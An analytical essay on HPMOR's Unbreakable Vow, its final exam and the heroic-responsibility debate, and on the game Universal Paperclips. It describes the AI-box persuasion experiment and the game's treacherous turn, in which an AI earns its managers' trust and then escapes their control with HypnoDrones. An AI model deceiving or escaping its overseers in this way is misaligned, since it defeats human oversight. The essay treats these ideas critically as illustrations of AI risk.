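Harry follows the middle reading when he threatens to make a cubic millimetre of antimatter. Voldemort protests that he can't be sure it is safe, and Harry answers that he is reasonably certain. His physics holds up. At the density of water, that much antimatter has a mass of one milligram, and it would annihilate a milligram of ordinary matter as well:

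E = mc² = (2 × 10⁻⁶ kg) × (3 × 10⁸ m/s)² ≈ 1.8 × 10¹¹ joules

That is about 43 tonnes of TNT, or roughly 1/350 of the Hiroshima bomb. It would kill everyone in the graveyard, including Harry, but it would not destroy the world. However, the Vow depends on Harry doing this calculation honestly and correctly. If he had been wrong by enough zeros, the Vow would not have stopped him.

LessWrong's readers found more gaps. They couldn't agree whether "the world" meant the planet or the people on it. One argued that all three people in the ritual must understand the Vow the same way, and that two randomly chosen followers of Voldemort, who had never heard of manned spaceflight, would certainly take "the world" to mean the Earth. Harry might then have to protect an empty planet long after everyone had left. Another reader, playing along, refused to help Harry, saying that he no longer had human values,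 only the Vow's, and would probably destroy the world while maximizing the probability of not destroying it.

People who try to specify an AI's goal must also decide what their words cover, whether the system is responsible for what it fails to do, how much risk is acceptable, and whose estimate of the risk counts. Voldemort also included something like human oversight, since Harry couldn't drop the Vow without Hermione's agreement. Voldemort didn't rely on the Vow alone and still planned to kill Harry.

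The comparison between the Vow and AI alignment has a large gap, though, because magic makes Harry keep the Vow and nothing comparable guarantees that an AI will follow its rules. The Vow therefore illustrates only the problem of choosing the rule, not inner alignment failure, which Yudkowsky says he had in mind with the paperclip example.

The Vow also turns out to be quite a good rule. A critical commenter on the interview observed that within days it stops Harry from doing something world-ending. It doesn't protect Voldemort, but he never asked for protection. One forum reader had thought the Vow was a perfect way to show the dangers of an AI with the wrong goals, and was sorry that Yudkowsky didn't seem to be using it for that.

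### The final exam

At the end of chapter 113, Harry is naked and holding his wand, facing Voldemort and 36 armed followers. Yudkowsky stopped there and told readers this was their final exam. They had 60 hours, until just after midnight Pacific time on 3 March 2015, to post a way for Harry to avoid immediate death. If nobody managed it, they would get "a shorter and sadder ending".

Under the rules, nobody would rescue Harry, and he could use only abilities that the story had already shown. Voldemort's followers would fire if Harry raised his wand or spoke in anything but Parseltongue, the snake language in which nobody can lie. Readers also couldn't have Harry persuade Voldemort to become good, because talking couldn't change the Dark Lord's "utility function".

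Yudkowsky added what he called Vinge's Principle, that anyone who knows exactly what a smart mind would do must be at least that smart. Readers therefore had to come up with Harry's brilliant idea themselves, instead of just writing that he thinks of one. If they wrote that Harry "should persuade Voldemort to let him out of the box", they also had to work out how.

The box was a hint for people who knew about AI risk. In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, one person plays an AI locked in a computer and tries to talk another person, the gatekeeper, into releasing it. Yudkowsky had won as the AI and kept his method secret. Many on LessWrong thought the exam was the same game with Harry as the AI, and one was 90% sure. Others complained that Parseltongue made the game too easy, since a real gatekeeper can't know whether the AI is telling the truth.

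Readers were mostly wrong about the answer. In chapter 114 Harry does keep Voldemort talking, but only as a distraction. He uses partial Transfiguration, his own technique for changing part of an object, to grow threads too fine to notice from the tip of his wand. He loops them around the followers' necks and Voldemort's wrists, turns them into carbon nanotubes and pulls them tight. One reader had come close. The first lines of chapter 1, published five years earlier, mention a glint of silver in the moonlight and falling black robes, and the reader guessed from them that Harry would make a very thin blade.

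The exam brought at least one person to LessWrong, who reported that after thinking of the beginnings of a solution, it took half an hour to find the forum, register and work out how to post. Others were annoyed. One reader called it a kind of blackmail to make people earn an ending that Yudkowsky had already written. The same reader thought HPMOR was meant to attract attention and donations to MIRI and CFAR and to get people to read more about rationality, and that the exam undermined both aims. Another looked through the solutions on the fan-fiction site and no longer felt any kinship with the wider readership.

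### What the critics disliked

In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, the pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1 gave the book 1.5 stars out of 5 but praised some "legitimately clever reworkings" of Rowling's world, such as the Interdict of Merlin. Fans find su3su2u1's sneering hard to get through. A commenter on the 2025 interview who shared many of the objections recommended reading them instead in a review by Alexander Wales, who also writes rationalist fiction.

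That commenter's main complaint was that only Quirrell really moves the plot. Harry talks a great deal about defeating death, but Quirrell becomes immortal, revives Hermione and brings Harry the Philosopher's Stone. Harry's failures also do him little harm. When he loses the use of his Time-Turner, a device for going back a few hours, Quirrell turns out to have one too. Yudkowsky had told Gretta that he avoided adding weaknesses to Harry and made the people around him stronger instead. If the commenter is right, he made Quirrell too strong. This matters because the book teaches by example, and readers rarely see Harry suffer for being wrong.

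William Friedman took up the argument again in 2026 in an essay, listed in Gwern.net's *'HP:MoR surveys' directory*, whose title calls the book "a Disney movie about a serial killer". The description fits at least Quirrell's part in the book. In chapter 19, Quirrell has older students hold Harry down until he begs, then sends him to a quiet room with chocolate and a light novel. Readers complained that the shift was jarring, and Yudkowsky now agrees. He had expected them to know that they were watching Voldemort win a boy's trust, but most didn't.

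Critics also thought that Voldemort made the exam too easy by leaving Harry his wand, and Yudkowsky considered rewriting chapter 113 so that one of the followers paralyses Harry first. Another commenter on the interview objected that in real life people beat a much stronger opponent through long preparation, whereas Harry wins in about a minute with a trick. Somebody replied that an intelligent enemy will have prepared for every known weakness, so only a surprise could work.

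The science isn't always right either, despite the promise in the preface that it is real. When McGonagall turns into a cat, Harry shouts that she has violated conservation of energy, that this destroys unitarity, and that signals could then travel faster than light. Unitarity means that the probabilities of all possible outcomes always add up to one, which doesn't require energy to be conserved. If a quantum system's Hamiltonian, the operator that governs how it changes, varies with time, the system's energy can change while the probabilities still add up to one. Physicists routinely describe an atom in a laser beam this way. Harry is a ten-year-old in shock, but few readers without a physics degree would know that he had made a mistake.

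Sometimes the reasoning is sound but readers can't follow it. In chapter 25, Harry concludes that the ancient people of Atlantis must have programmed magic to respond to particular words. Then he thinks of "Wingardium Leviosa" and slumps over the breakfast table. Yudkowsky meant this to show that Harry had realized his theory was wrong, because the spell is in garbled Latin and Atlantis fell thousands of years before Latin existed. Many readers, including Gretta, didn't realize that Harry had rejected the theory. Yudkowsky told her that if he could add one word to the whole book, it would be "Contradiction", right after the spell.

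## What is heroic responsibility, and whom did it recruit?

Heroic responsibility is HPMOR's ideal that a person is responsible for the outcome, even after handing the task to someone else. Harry explains it to Hermione in chapter 75, when she is trying to stop the bullying at Hogwarts and thinks telling Professor McGonagall is the responsible thing to do. He replies that this is only what somebody playing a responsible girl would do. A hero has to accept that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". If McGonagall hears about the bullies and doesn't stop them, Hermione has failed too, and neither the school rules nor her best efforts excuse her.

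The idea of heroic responsibility is older than the story. LessWrong's wiki entry *Heroic Responsibility* (2020) collects posts on the subject, including several essays that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, such as *Shut up and do the impossible!* These essays are decent evidence that he meant Harry's speech seriously. Some readers have doubted that he did, because he reportedly vouches only for the science and reasoning in the story and for the words of Godric Gryffindor, one of the school's founders.

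### What readers took from the speech

On the mildest reading, Harry is telling Hermione to take responsibility for the outcome. She may go to McGonagall, but then she has to check that the bullying has stopped and try something else if it hasn't. John Wentworth's *Heroic Responsibility* (2025) illustrates this with a car dealership. A customer complains about a faulty part, and the sales, legal, garage and finance departments pass the complaint around because it is nobody's job. The owner has to deal with it, since the owner's business will lose the money. The same is true if an employee keeps failing to send out the advertisements, or if the owner hires an outside agency and its departments pass the problem around, because the cars don't sell no matter whose fault it is. The owner can delegate all of this, as long as somebody does it.

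Several commenters replied that this is simply what owning a business means. They wanted an example of someone with no such duty, and one of them suggested E. D. Morel, a clerk at a British shipping company in the 1890s. Morel noticed that his firm was shipping guns and manacles to the Congo and bringing back rubber. He worked out that somebody was taking the rubber by force, and he campaigned to stop it, though his job required none of this.

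Yudkowsky has given a domestic example. His partner had seasonal depression, and the 60-watt light boxes on the market didn't help enough. She went to Chile for the northern winter, and he ordered 25 LED bulbs of 15 watts each, 375 watts in all, to build an artificial sky on her ceiling. He doubted that he would have done either thing without his strange idea of responsibility. (Another reader had painted a ceiling light blue on the advice of a sleep researcher, and reported that this cheap fix had more or less cured the same problem.)

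Many readers hear a harsher claim in the speech, that the people in charge can't do their jobs. Harry does seem to assume that telling McGonagall won't be enough. One reader, who had given up on the book in chapter 53, preferred to tell McGonagall, watch what happens, and escalate if the bullying continues. Another, who had read all of it, answered that Harry had good reason for his distrust, because the adults at Hogwarts are constantly surprised by the horrors in their own school. They disagreed mostly about whether McGonagall is good at her job, and the answer to that doesn't apply to a hospital or a laboratory.

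The most dangerous reading of heroic responsibility is that a hero may act alone, over everyone else's objections. Harry doesn't quite say this, but he tells Hermione that someone else being in charge is no excuse and that she must do whatever it takes. A reader who already distrusts the people in charge can easily conclude that overriding them is justified.

### The nurse's objection

In October 2014, Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a nurse in Ottawa who posted as Swimmer963, started an argument about heroic responsibility. Her post has 216 comments, more than any other post LessWrong lists under the subject.

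She quoted Scott Alexander, who was then training as a doctor, on what happens in a hospital after an odd test result. The intern takes it to a specialist, who orders a scan without knowing how it is done. A technician produces a number with only a vague idea of what it is for. A pharmacist works out the dose for a patient he knows almost nothing about, and the patient gets better anyway. Alexander thought interns had to lose their delusions of heroism and learn to be good gears in a large machine.

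Dixon-Luinenburg predicted that if average people in average jobs took up heroic responsibility, they would all interfere with one another's work and 99% of them would quit within a year. If she told the good nurses on her own unit about it, she expected them to think she was looking down on them or to burn out. She decided not to tell them, which bothered her because she wanted rationality to help everyone.

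In the comments, she described a patient whose case shows why a nurse should be slow to overrule a doctor. He weighed 600 pounds, had heart failure, and was finding it harder and harder to breathe. Normally he would have gone onto a ventilator on about the third day, but at his weight that would have meant about six months in hospital. Larger doses of the drug meant to clear his lungs could have made his kidneys fail or left him deaf. The doctor had good reasons to wait, and Dixon-Luinenburg wasn't sure the two of them had disagreed much.

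Some replies were harder on the ideal than she was. One commenter thought it suited only a fictional hero, whose author protects him and who lives among a few hundred thousand wizards at most. Real hospitals need good habits and good teams, so that no patient's health depends on whether one nurse feels heroic that day. Another worried about blame. If everybody is responsible for everything and Alice makes a mistake, then Bob, Carol and Dan are also at fault for not stopping her, and the hospital can't hold anybody to account.

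The best defence came from a reader who thought that people were applying the ideal too narrowly. A nurse who answers for everything must answer for the hospital as well as for the patient in front of her. If defying the doctor would do more harm to the hospital than good to the patient, heroic responsibility requires her to keep quiet and watch someone make a horrible mistake. I find nothing wrong with the logic

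, but it takes away most of what made Harry's speech exciting. The same reader concluded that for most people the ideal means, in practice, donating money, doing some political activism and obeying the law.

Dixon-Luinenburg still wrote that heroic responsibility was now part of her values whether she liked it or not, and that she would probably leave nursing. Hers is one of the clearer cases of the ideal leading someone to give up a job.

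### Frodo and Samwise

In January 2015 Dixon-Luinenburg published *The Importance of Sidekicks*, a defence of people who don't want to be heroes. At a CFAR test session, an instructor had talked about an "aura of destiny", which meant something like seeing yourself as you will be in 25 years, once you have saved the world. She couldn't do it. A friend asked whether she could be like Samwise in *The Lord of the Rings* instead, and she realized she could. She would find someone whose work she believed in and make sure they succeeded.

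This is less meek than it sounds. A friend of hers pointed out that Sam stands up to Frodo and keeps the mission going even when Frodo is ruining it. Sam takes responsibility for the outcome without wanting to be in charge. Wentworth later made a similar point in his comments when he called competent team players who take the initiative "spectacularly high value".

Dixon-Luinenburg suspected that the community's focus on heroes drove away many people like her, and she had thought about leaving herself. Yudkowsky apologized in reply for any part he had played in this. She noticed that everyone who supported her publicly was a woman, while most of the people who thanked her privately were men, and she wondered whether men were more ashamed of wanting to be sidekicks. One commenter feared that self-declared heroes would exploit self-declared sidekicks, and thought the community should talk less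 about heroes instead of finding a supporting role for everyone else.

A field that recruits through a story about a hero could well end up short of people who enjoy dull, necessary work. A little testimony suggests that alignment has this problem. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) draws on its author's summer at Constellation, an office that many AI safety organizations share. Several newcomers there were surprised by unclear expectations and dropped tasks among more senior people, some of whom were superb in an emergency and much less reliable the rest of the time. But this testimony covers one office in one summer, and many workplaces that don't recruit through fiction also have bad managers.

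### Has it done more harm than good?

The argument resumed on the EA Forum after an organizer gave a talk to leaders of university EA groups. The speaker read out Harry's speech as a favourite quotation and said the movement had become timid since the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, a major EA donor, went to prison for fraud. The speaker thought effective altruists should feel more heroic responsibility, while ruling out violence and keeping some hard limits.

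A critic answered that the ideal's track record was bad even without FTX. The critic argued that 100 people who each solve 1% of a problem will solve all of it, but if each tries to solve the whole problem and manages only 0.01%, together they solve 1%. The critic also thought that heroic responsibility led people to cut corners, undervalue management and maintenance, and leave useful jobs because they couldn't see how those jobs would fix everything. They might also talk themselves into a long shot by giving it a 1% chance of working when the real chance was 0.0001%.

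The speaker had never met anyone who left a useful job for that reason, and thought that people who take too little responsibility do far more damage. We don't notice this damage because nobody writes news stories about billionaires who could have reduced poverty and didn't. This is a good point about people in general, but the critic was only advising effective altruists, who are already unusually inclined to feel responsible. The speaker partly accepted this. Neither of them had counted cases, so the "track record" here is based only on their impressions of people they knew.

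Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, has made a more serious criticism, suggesting that heroic responsibility, or something like it, was contributing to the race to build superintelligence. Several companies are in that race without the public's consent, and each thinks or says this is justified because it is trying to save the world. Heroic responsibility would also seem to oblige Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to fight the board that tried to fire him in 2023, if he believed it was interfering with his mission. Boards, courts and the separation of powers exist partly because people are biased and can't easily tell when they are. Dai concluded that it was irresponsible to spread an ideal that encourages people to ignore these institutions.

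One commenter argued that the heads of the AI companies mostly want power, which differs from wanting to take responsibility, since a responsible person will often turn down money and prestige and stick with a problem after it goes out of fashion. Dai asked how anyone could tell the difference, and whether it mattered much if power corrupts most people anyway. Another commenter said that Yudkowsky has always required heroes to follow ordinary moral rules, especially when the stakes are high, so anyone who starts an AI company to join a doomed race has misunderstood him. That may be a fair account of Yudkowsky's views, but it doesn't address Dai's worry about what people will do with the idea after misunderstanding it.

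Dai's argument is much weaker as a historical account. He allowed that the companies' leaders might have picked up the attitude somewhere other than Yudkowsky's writing, and founders were convinced of their own importance long before 2010. Another reader noticed that the position is also somewhat comical, since anyone who decides they must personally stop would-be heroes from dooming us is taking on the same role.

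### Thirty well-meaning people

Part of Dai's worry has a precise form, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that 30 researchers each discover a method that would make a dangerous AI easier to build. Publishing it would be harmful, and any one of them can do it. They all mean well, and they are fairly sensible, so each has only a 5% chance of wrongly judging that publication would do good. If they judge independently, the chance that all 30 hold back is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The chance that somebody publishes is therefore

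1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

So a group of people who are each right 95% of the time will do the harmful thing 79% of the time. To bring the group's risk back down to 5%, each of them would need an error rate of about 0.17%, and few people are that reliable about anything difficult. Talking to one another is much easier. If nobody publishes until a second person independently agrees, the risk falls to 45%, and if three have to agree, it falls to 19%. With a majority vote, it is practically zero.

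The independence matters a lot, because people who have read the same books may well make the same mistakes. In the extreme case they all go wrong together. The risk is then only 5%, but a vote doesn't reduce it, because everybody votes the same way.

The unilateralist's curse is a strong objection to acting alone. It also counts against a general distrust of institutions, since boards and reviewers are among the ways 30 people can pool their judgment. It is only a weak objection to taking responsibility for the outcome, because a researcher who cared about the outcome would notice that 29 competent people had looked at the same method and kept it to themselves, and would want to know why.

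However, sometimes the other 29 haven't looked. Morel's colleagues presumably hadn't considered the guns and the rubber and then decided to do nothing, so their silence was no evidence that he was wrong. In such cases, somebody has to go first. *Does Somebody Have To*, a speech for the Secular Solstice, a midwinter ceremony popular among rationalists, is about telling these two situations apart. It keeps heroic responsibility but adds a question for anyone about to take responsibility for the world, which is how they know that no one else will.

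The calculation assumes that everyone means well. In *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025), the pseudonymous Dumbledore's Army points out that villains take heroic responsibility too. Both Martin Luther King and Osama bin Laden led movements when they could have decided that it wasn't their job.

Critics sometimes mention the Zizians here, a small group that formed on the fringes of the Bay Area rationalist community and later fell out with it. The Associated Press reported in 2025 on the group's links to six deaths in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont, including that of a US Border Patrol agent, and prosecutors have charged several people connected with it. One LessWrong commenter cited the group as an example of what can happen when someone unstable hears that they should optimize for what they believe is good. The evidence that any book caused the violence is very weak.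 Almost everyone in that community had read the same things, including the people the group turned against, and hardly any of HPMOR's readers have hurt anybody. The group also had elaborate doctrines that don't come from the story.

### Who came, and who burned out

Surveys have recorded how people entered the field, but not which ideal attracted them. The usual picture of heroic responsibility's recruits as young, ambitious, self-taught and inclined to overwork is therefore mostly an impression. Some of it fits the people who have told their stories. Sonia Joseph was young, and Alex Turner was partly self-taught, having entered the field through reading while working toward a doctorate.

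A willingness to work on an unpopular problem is the most plausible item on the list. When HPMOR was coming out, nobody expected a private citizen to do anything about AI risk, and even on LessWrong few people thought unfriendly AI was the most likely catastrophe. Someone who waited for the problem to become their job would have waited a long time. An ideal of acting without waiting should appeal to the kind of person the field needed then. It is probably less useful as a filter now that the large AI companies pay people to do alignment research.

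It is hard to know whether the speech made anybody ambitious. One commenter on the EA talk said they were already more motivated in this way than their siblings at ten, and suspected the difference came from genes or early childhood. If so, Harry's speech gave these readers a name for something they already felt, and perhaps showed them where to find others like themselves. Dixon-Luinenburg is a partial counterexample, since she wanted to be a nurse and had a hard time wanting anything else, but changed her plans anyway.

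In a recent survey of around 80 people in AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, 56% reported guilt, and about 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* warns that the sample is small, self-selected and broader than AI safety. Even with a random sample of 80, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The survey also doesn't show whether people who believed in heroic responsibility were worse off than their colleagues.

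The figures look less unusual beside those for young academics. In figures a commenter collected, 42% of early-career academics had frequent imposter thoughts, compared with 60% in the survey who reported imposter syndrome, and 51% had considered leaving because of their mental health at work. The questions differed, so the percentages can't be compared closely. But academics feel the strain without believing that they are saving the world, and people in AI safety share some of their more ordinary troubles, such as insecure work. By one estimate, AI safety organizations had about 1,100 full-time jobs in 2025, while people who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. Many of those fellowships last only a few months, after which fellows have to apply for something else.

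A senior programme manager gave the Constellation resident a different explanation. The manager said people in AI safety burn out even when they aren't working the longest hours, because there is always another reason to continue and stopping is hard to justify. One newcomer that summer was sure about making a major life change to work in the field, but burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional path. That person already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and people at Constellation talked about AI at lunch, at home and at parties. If the manager is right, the belief that brings people into the field also wears them out, and the field can't simply get rid of it.

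Jessica Taylor's testimony is the most direct, because she used the term herself. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) describes her time as a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017. In the discussion that followed, she recalled thinking that she wasn't taking heroic responsibility, because she worked on AI risk without taking on the whole problem. People around her encouraged her to take on more. Afterwards she felt very bad about having accepted responsibilities for solving AI safety that she couldn't meet, and she even worried that some of her blog posts criticizing rationalists might lead to the world's destruction. She thought her personality was probably part of the reason. Someone replying from MIRI's side accepted that she was reporting her memories truthfully.

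Dixon-Luinenburg predicted that 99% of average people would quit within a year. That looks far too pessimistic for alignment researchers, who aren't average. MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, reports that about 80% of its alumni are still in AI safety, though some of them are probably moving between temporary posts.

Others have stayed by giving up the ideal, or at least the part about fault. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* calls it delusional to work on AI risk in the belief that there must be some way to fix it single-handedly. Holly Elmore, who campaigns against building superintelligence, writes in *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility* that she often gets angry with herself for not persuading more people. This feels like compassion and duty, she writes, but is really "a delusion of omnipotence". When she remembers that the threat isn't her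 fault, she usually cries, and a few minutes later she can go back to work.

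## What does a player learn from Universal Paperclips?

In *Universal Paperclips*, the player destroys the world and may not notice until most of it is gone. A fast player can do this in an afternoon.

Frank Lantz, who directed New York University's Game Center, released the game on 9 October 2017. He wanted to learn JavaScript, and according to 50 Years of Text Games' *2017* he liked clicker games partly because other people considered them garbage. According to GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, he also wanted to make a smaller game like Kittens Game, which he loved, and had been following the debate about AI safety. The paperclip thought experiment seemed to him a perfect theme, because somebody playing a clicker game already behaves like a machine with a pointless goal. He planned to finish the game in a weekend, but it took nine months. His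 wife Hilary Lantz, a software designer, worked out the equations for the game's growth.

The game was free and spread fast. Wired reported that 450,000 people played it in the first 11 days, most of them to the end, and the total eventually reached two million. The Verge warned readers not to start if they had anything important to do that day or the next. Lantz thought the game was popular partly because it came out when there was just enough public discussion of AI safety. Many players had therefore presumably heard something about dangerous AI before they started playing.

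### Selling clips

50 Years of Text Games reproduces a screen from the first minutes of Universal Paperclips. The player has made 37 clips by hand and sold eight of them at 25 cents each. Public demand is 32%.

Demand depends on the price. Before any upgrades, with the price in dollars, the rule is

demand = (8 ÷ price)%

At 25 cents this gives 8 ÷ 0.25 = 32%, which matches the screen, and at eight cents it gives 100%. The 37 clips have used 37 inches of a 1,000-inch spool of wire. A new spool costs $16, so each clip costs 1.6 cents to make and is profitable even at five cents. In *Universal Paperclips Bot*, a player called metanomial published a short program that plays this stage automatically. It starts with a price of eight cents and lowers it to five by the time it has made 15,000 clips.

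So far the AI has to make clips that people will buy, because it needs money for wire. This suits its human managers, who presumably want a profitable business. But the large counter at the top of the screen shows clips, not profit. Alignment researchers call such a number a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Pursuing the proxy does the managers no harm as long as the AI depends on customers.

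The player soon buys AutoClippers, which make clips without any clicking, and later MegaClippers, which are 500 times as powerful. Each MegaClipper is no better than the first, but the price keeps rising. According to the price list in Universal Paperclips Wiki's *MegaClippers*, the first costs $500, and after that a player who owns *n* of them pays 1,000 × 1.07ⁿ dollars for the next. That is $1,967 for a player who owns ten and $867,716 for one who owns a hundred.

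A player who just keeps buying machines therefore gets stuck, and has to look for money and better technology elsewhere. The player can invest in the stock market, take over a rival company, Global Fasteners, for $1 million, and then buy a full monopoly for $10 million. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, the takeover multiplies public demand by five and the monopoly by ten. A slogan adds 50% and a catchy jingle doubles the result. Together they raise demand 150-fold, so demand for a 25-cent clip, which started at 32%, would now be 4,800%.

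Computing power is the best investment of all. More processors make the AI more creative, and creativity unlocks new projects. The game's script, which anyone can read in a browser, contains the formula for *n* processors:

creativity speed = log₁₀(n) × n^1.1 + n − 1

One processor produces no creativity, ten produce about 21.6 and a hundred produce about 416, so going from ten to a hundred multiplies creativity by about 19. The game illustrates instrumental convergence, because a player who wanted paperclips now has a stock portfolio, a monopoly and a growing supercomputer, all of which would have been just as useful for a different goal, such as making staples.

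### A new era of trust

The managers limit the AI's computing power through trust. Each point of trust lets the player add one processor or one unit of memory. One player's notes, also called *Universal Paperclips*, record that the player gets the first extra point at 3,000 clips. After that, making clips is a slow way to earn trust, and it is much quicker to do people favours:

| Project | Trust gained |
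|---|---|
| Curing male pattern baldness | 20 |
| Solving global warming | 15 |
| World peace | 12 |
| Curing cancer | 10 |
| Writing a limerick | 1 |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 1 |
| A $500,000 gift to the supervisors | 1 |

The player needs 100 points to finish this stage, and the first four projects supply 57 of them. A player who is still short near the end can get more points by giving the supervisors money. The first gift costs $500,000, and each later gift costs twice as much as the one before. Going from 90 points to 100 this way takes ten gifts and $511.5 million.

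Coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal behind HPMOR's mirror, is one of the game's ordinary projects. It earns the player a twentieth as much trust as curing baldness, and the player needs it mainly to unlock the cures. Its description includes the phrase "a new era of trust", which also appears on the project "Release the HypnoDrones".

The game describes the HypnoDrones as flying advertisements, but once the player spends the 100 points and releases them, the human managers, customers and prices stop mattering. In PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before*, Lantz said he had in mind from the start that the player would do amazing things to prove their loyalty and then "instantly throw all of it under the bus". Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak because good behaviour is the best way to become strong. Yudkowsky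 told Wired that Lantz had got this part about right. The AI builds the drones but doesn't release them until it is ready, and it is too smart to need a long war with the humans.

Players don't have to hate anybody to release the HypnoDrones. They have cured cancer because it was worth ten points, and they release the drones because that is the next button. Ten times a second, metanomial's program looks for any project it has the resources for and selects it. The code handles the HypnoDrones the same way as a 25% improvement to the AutoClippers.

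### The Earth, and everything else

In the second stage, some drones gather matter, others turn it into wire, and factories made of clips turn the wire into more clips. Partway through the playthrough in 50 Years of Text Games, the AI has 5.9 octillion grams of matter available, about the mass of the Earth, and is collecting 4.8 quadrillion grams a second. At that rate it would need about 39,000 years to collect it all.

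The player finishes much sooner because one upgrade makes the drones 100 times as effective and the next makes them 1,000 times as effective. HackerNoon's *How AI could destroy the universe with paperclips* reports that its author took 4 hours and 5 minutes to use up the entire universe. Vice's *This game about paperclips will make you ponder the apocalypse* notes that *Cookie Clicker*, an earlier hit, had used the same explosive growth for a joke about cookies. Lantz took the growth literally, and told GamesBeat that people aren't built to understand exponential growth intuitively but that a good clicker game lets them feel its weight. The game probably teaches this best, since even a player who can calculate 1.07¹⁰⁰ may be surprised when the planet runs out.

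The AI then takes its factories apart and sends self-copying probes into space. On one late screen, the player has launched 2,385 probes, which have produced 77.6 octillion descendants, equivalent to about 85 doublings. They have explored less than 0.007% of the universe.

The player decides how much trust to give the probes. More trusted probes work better but are more likely to suffer "value drift", the game's term for ceasing to share the AI's goal. By this point 5.9 octillion of the descendants, about 7.6%, have drifted and stopped making clips, and some of them attack the loyal ones. The AI now has the managers' problem, because it needs capable agents too far away to supervise and can't be sure they will keep sharing its goal. It handles this no better than the managers did, although it can absorb the losses.

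When there is no matter left, the Emperor of Drift, who speaks for the defeated probes, offers the AI exile in a new universe. If the player accepts, the game starts again with a small bonus. If the player refuses, the AI permanently eliminates value drift and starts dismantling its probes and drones, then its factories, and finally its own processors and memory to recover the last scraps of material. The counter stops at 30 septendecillion clips, a three followed by 55 zeros.

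In this ending, the AI dismantles its own mind because a processor is more useful as wire once there is nothing else left to make clips from. It had protected and enlarged its mind for the whole game only because that helped it make clips. A player could easily think that it wanted to survive for its own sake, which is a common misunderstanding of instrumental convergence.

It is less clear that a real paperclip maximizer would refuse the offer. Another universe might hold another 30 septendecillion clips, and the AI would give up only scraps to get there. It should accept if it believes the Emperor and cares about clips in any universe, but refuse if it cares only about clips in this one. Lantz never says which it cares about, and the difference doesn't matter until the end of the game.

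### Persuasion by rules

The game scholar Ian Bogost introduced the term "procedural rhetoric" for persuasion through a game's rules and what they reward. To argue that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources, a designer can make resources useful in the game and let players go and get them, instead of just asserting the claim as a writer might.

Bogost has also seen how badly this can go. In 2010 he made *Cow Clicker* to ridicule the Facebook games of the time. Each player got a cow and could click it once every six hours, which increased a counter. When Lantz suggested ways to make it more interesting and fun, Bogost answered, "no, that's the point, Frank." He had built the criticism into the rules, but many players simply enjoyed them, and the game became a hit.

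A reasonable test of whether a game like this teaches a claim is whether people who are only trying to win end up acting it out, even though the rules allow other choices. *Universal Paperclips* does well on this test for instrumental convergence. Players don't have to buy processors at any particular moment or raise money on the stock market, but they work out for themselves that these things help.

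Players learn less from the betrayal. They can reach the next stage only by releasing the drones, even if they would rather go on curing diseases and selling clips at a fair price. Their decision to release the drones therefore reflects Lantz's design and is no evidence about what an AI would choose. Value drift falls somewhere in between. Players do have to weigh capable probes against loyal ones, but only because Lantz assumed that more trust produces more drift. They can learn what follows from that assumption, but not whether it is true.

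Lantz makes a different claim for the game, that its players are evidence for the orthogonality thesis. The thesis holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. In Y Combinator's *Frank Lantz* (2018), he points out that the person playing is intelligent and yet "completely and utterly entranced by this arbitrary goal to make paperclips". People often find the thesis hard to believe because they expect a very smart machine to realize that paperclips are silly, but players know this and still keep playing late into the night.

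It is a good argument, but unlike a paperclip maximizer, people have other goals. They play for fun, and the clips are only a way of keeping score. After a few hours they get hungry or have to go to work, and they close the tab.

Lantz wants players to become absorbed in the game and then step back and wonder what else in their lives is like this. When the interviewer asked whether the average player takes away such lessons, he wasn't sure. "Maybe I'm painting a picture of something that's not really happening," he said.

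### What players took from it

Players have drawn different lessons from the game. *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips*, a Business Insider article, presents it as showing why AI could be a huge danger to humanity. *This addictive free paperclip game is also a terrifying lesson*, also from Business Insider, presents it as a warning that thinking machines could make people unnecessary, which is closer to a worry about jobs. After making 700 million clips in three hours, the article's writer felt they had done nothing at all.

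Others saw the game as being about capitalism. PCGamesInsider.biz called the ending the ultimate conclusion of consumerism and asked Lantz if that was right. He agreed that the theme was there but said he wasn't trying to convey a specific message. When Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI* asked why AIs are frightening, he replied that they are "like us but not us", and joked that they sneak in at night and steal our prescription medicine.

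For some players, the game was mostly about wanting things. A writer for Vice describes a friend who got choked up as the last of the universe ran out and asked over a messaging app to have his hand held. Another Vice writer felt a sense of accomplishment despite having achieved nothing. How-To Geek's *A clicker game about paperclips changed how I think about gaming* describes a real change of mind, but one about games.

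Interpretations differ even on who the player is in the game. Lantz says that the player is the AI. Rhizome found that after a few hours, playing felt more like being an amateur researcher who has let a boxed AI use some of their processing power. On that reading, the player is one of the people who should have stopped the AI but kept approving its requests. Schmalzer (2019), in *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, reads the game as a way of thinking like the computer, which is much closer to Lantz's view.

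PCGamesInsider.biz also seems to have missed value drift. Its article describes the player's drones meeting and defeating "other galactic races", but the enemies are the AI's own former probes. The Emperor of Drift tells the AI this in a message headed "Everything We Are Was In You". If somebody who finished the game and interviewed its designer could miss this, many players probably did too. Players are less likely to miss the betrayal, because they have to press the button that triggers it.

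### What Lantz left out

The AI in *Universal Paperclips* has its goal from the first click, without any training, and that goal is exactly the one written on the button. By contrast, today's developers train a model on data and reward certain behaviour, and it may end up pursuing a different goal from the one they intended. The game follows Bostrom's version of the thought experiment, in which people choose a bad goal, so it teaches little about inner alignment failure until the probes start drifting from their original goal. Even then, the player sees only how many probes were lost, not how they changed.

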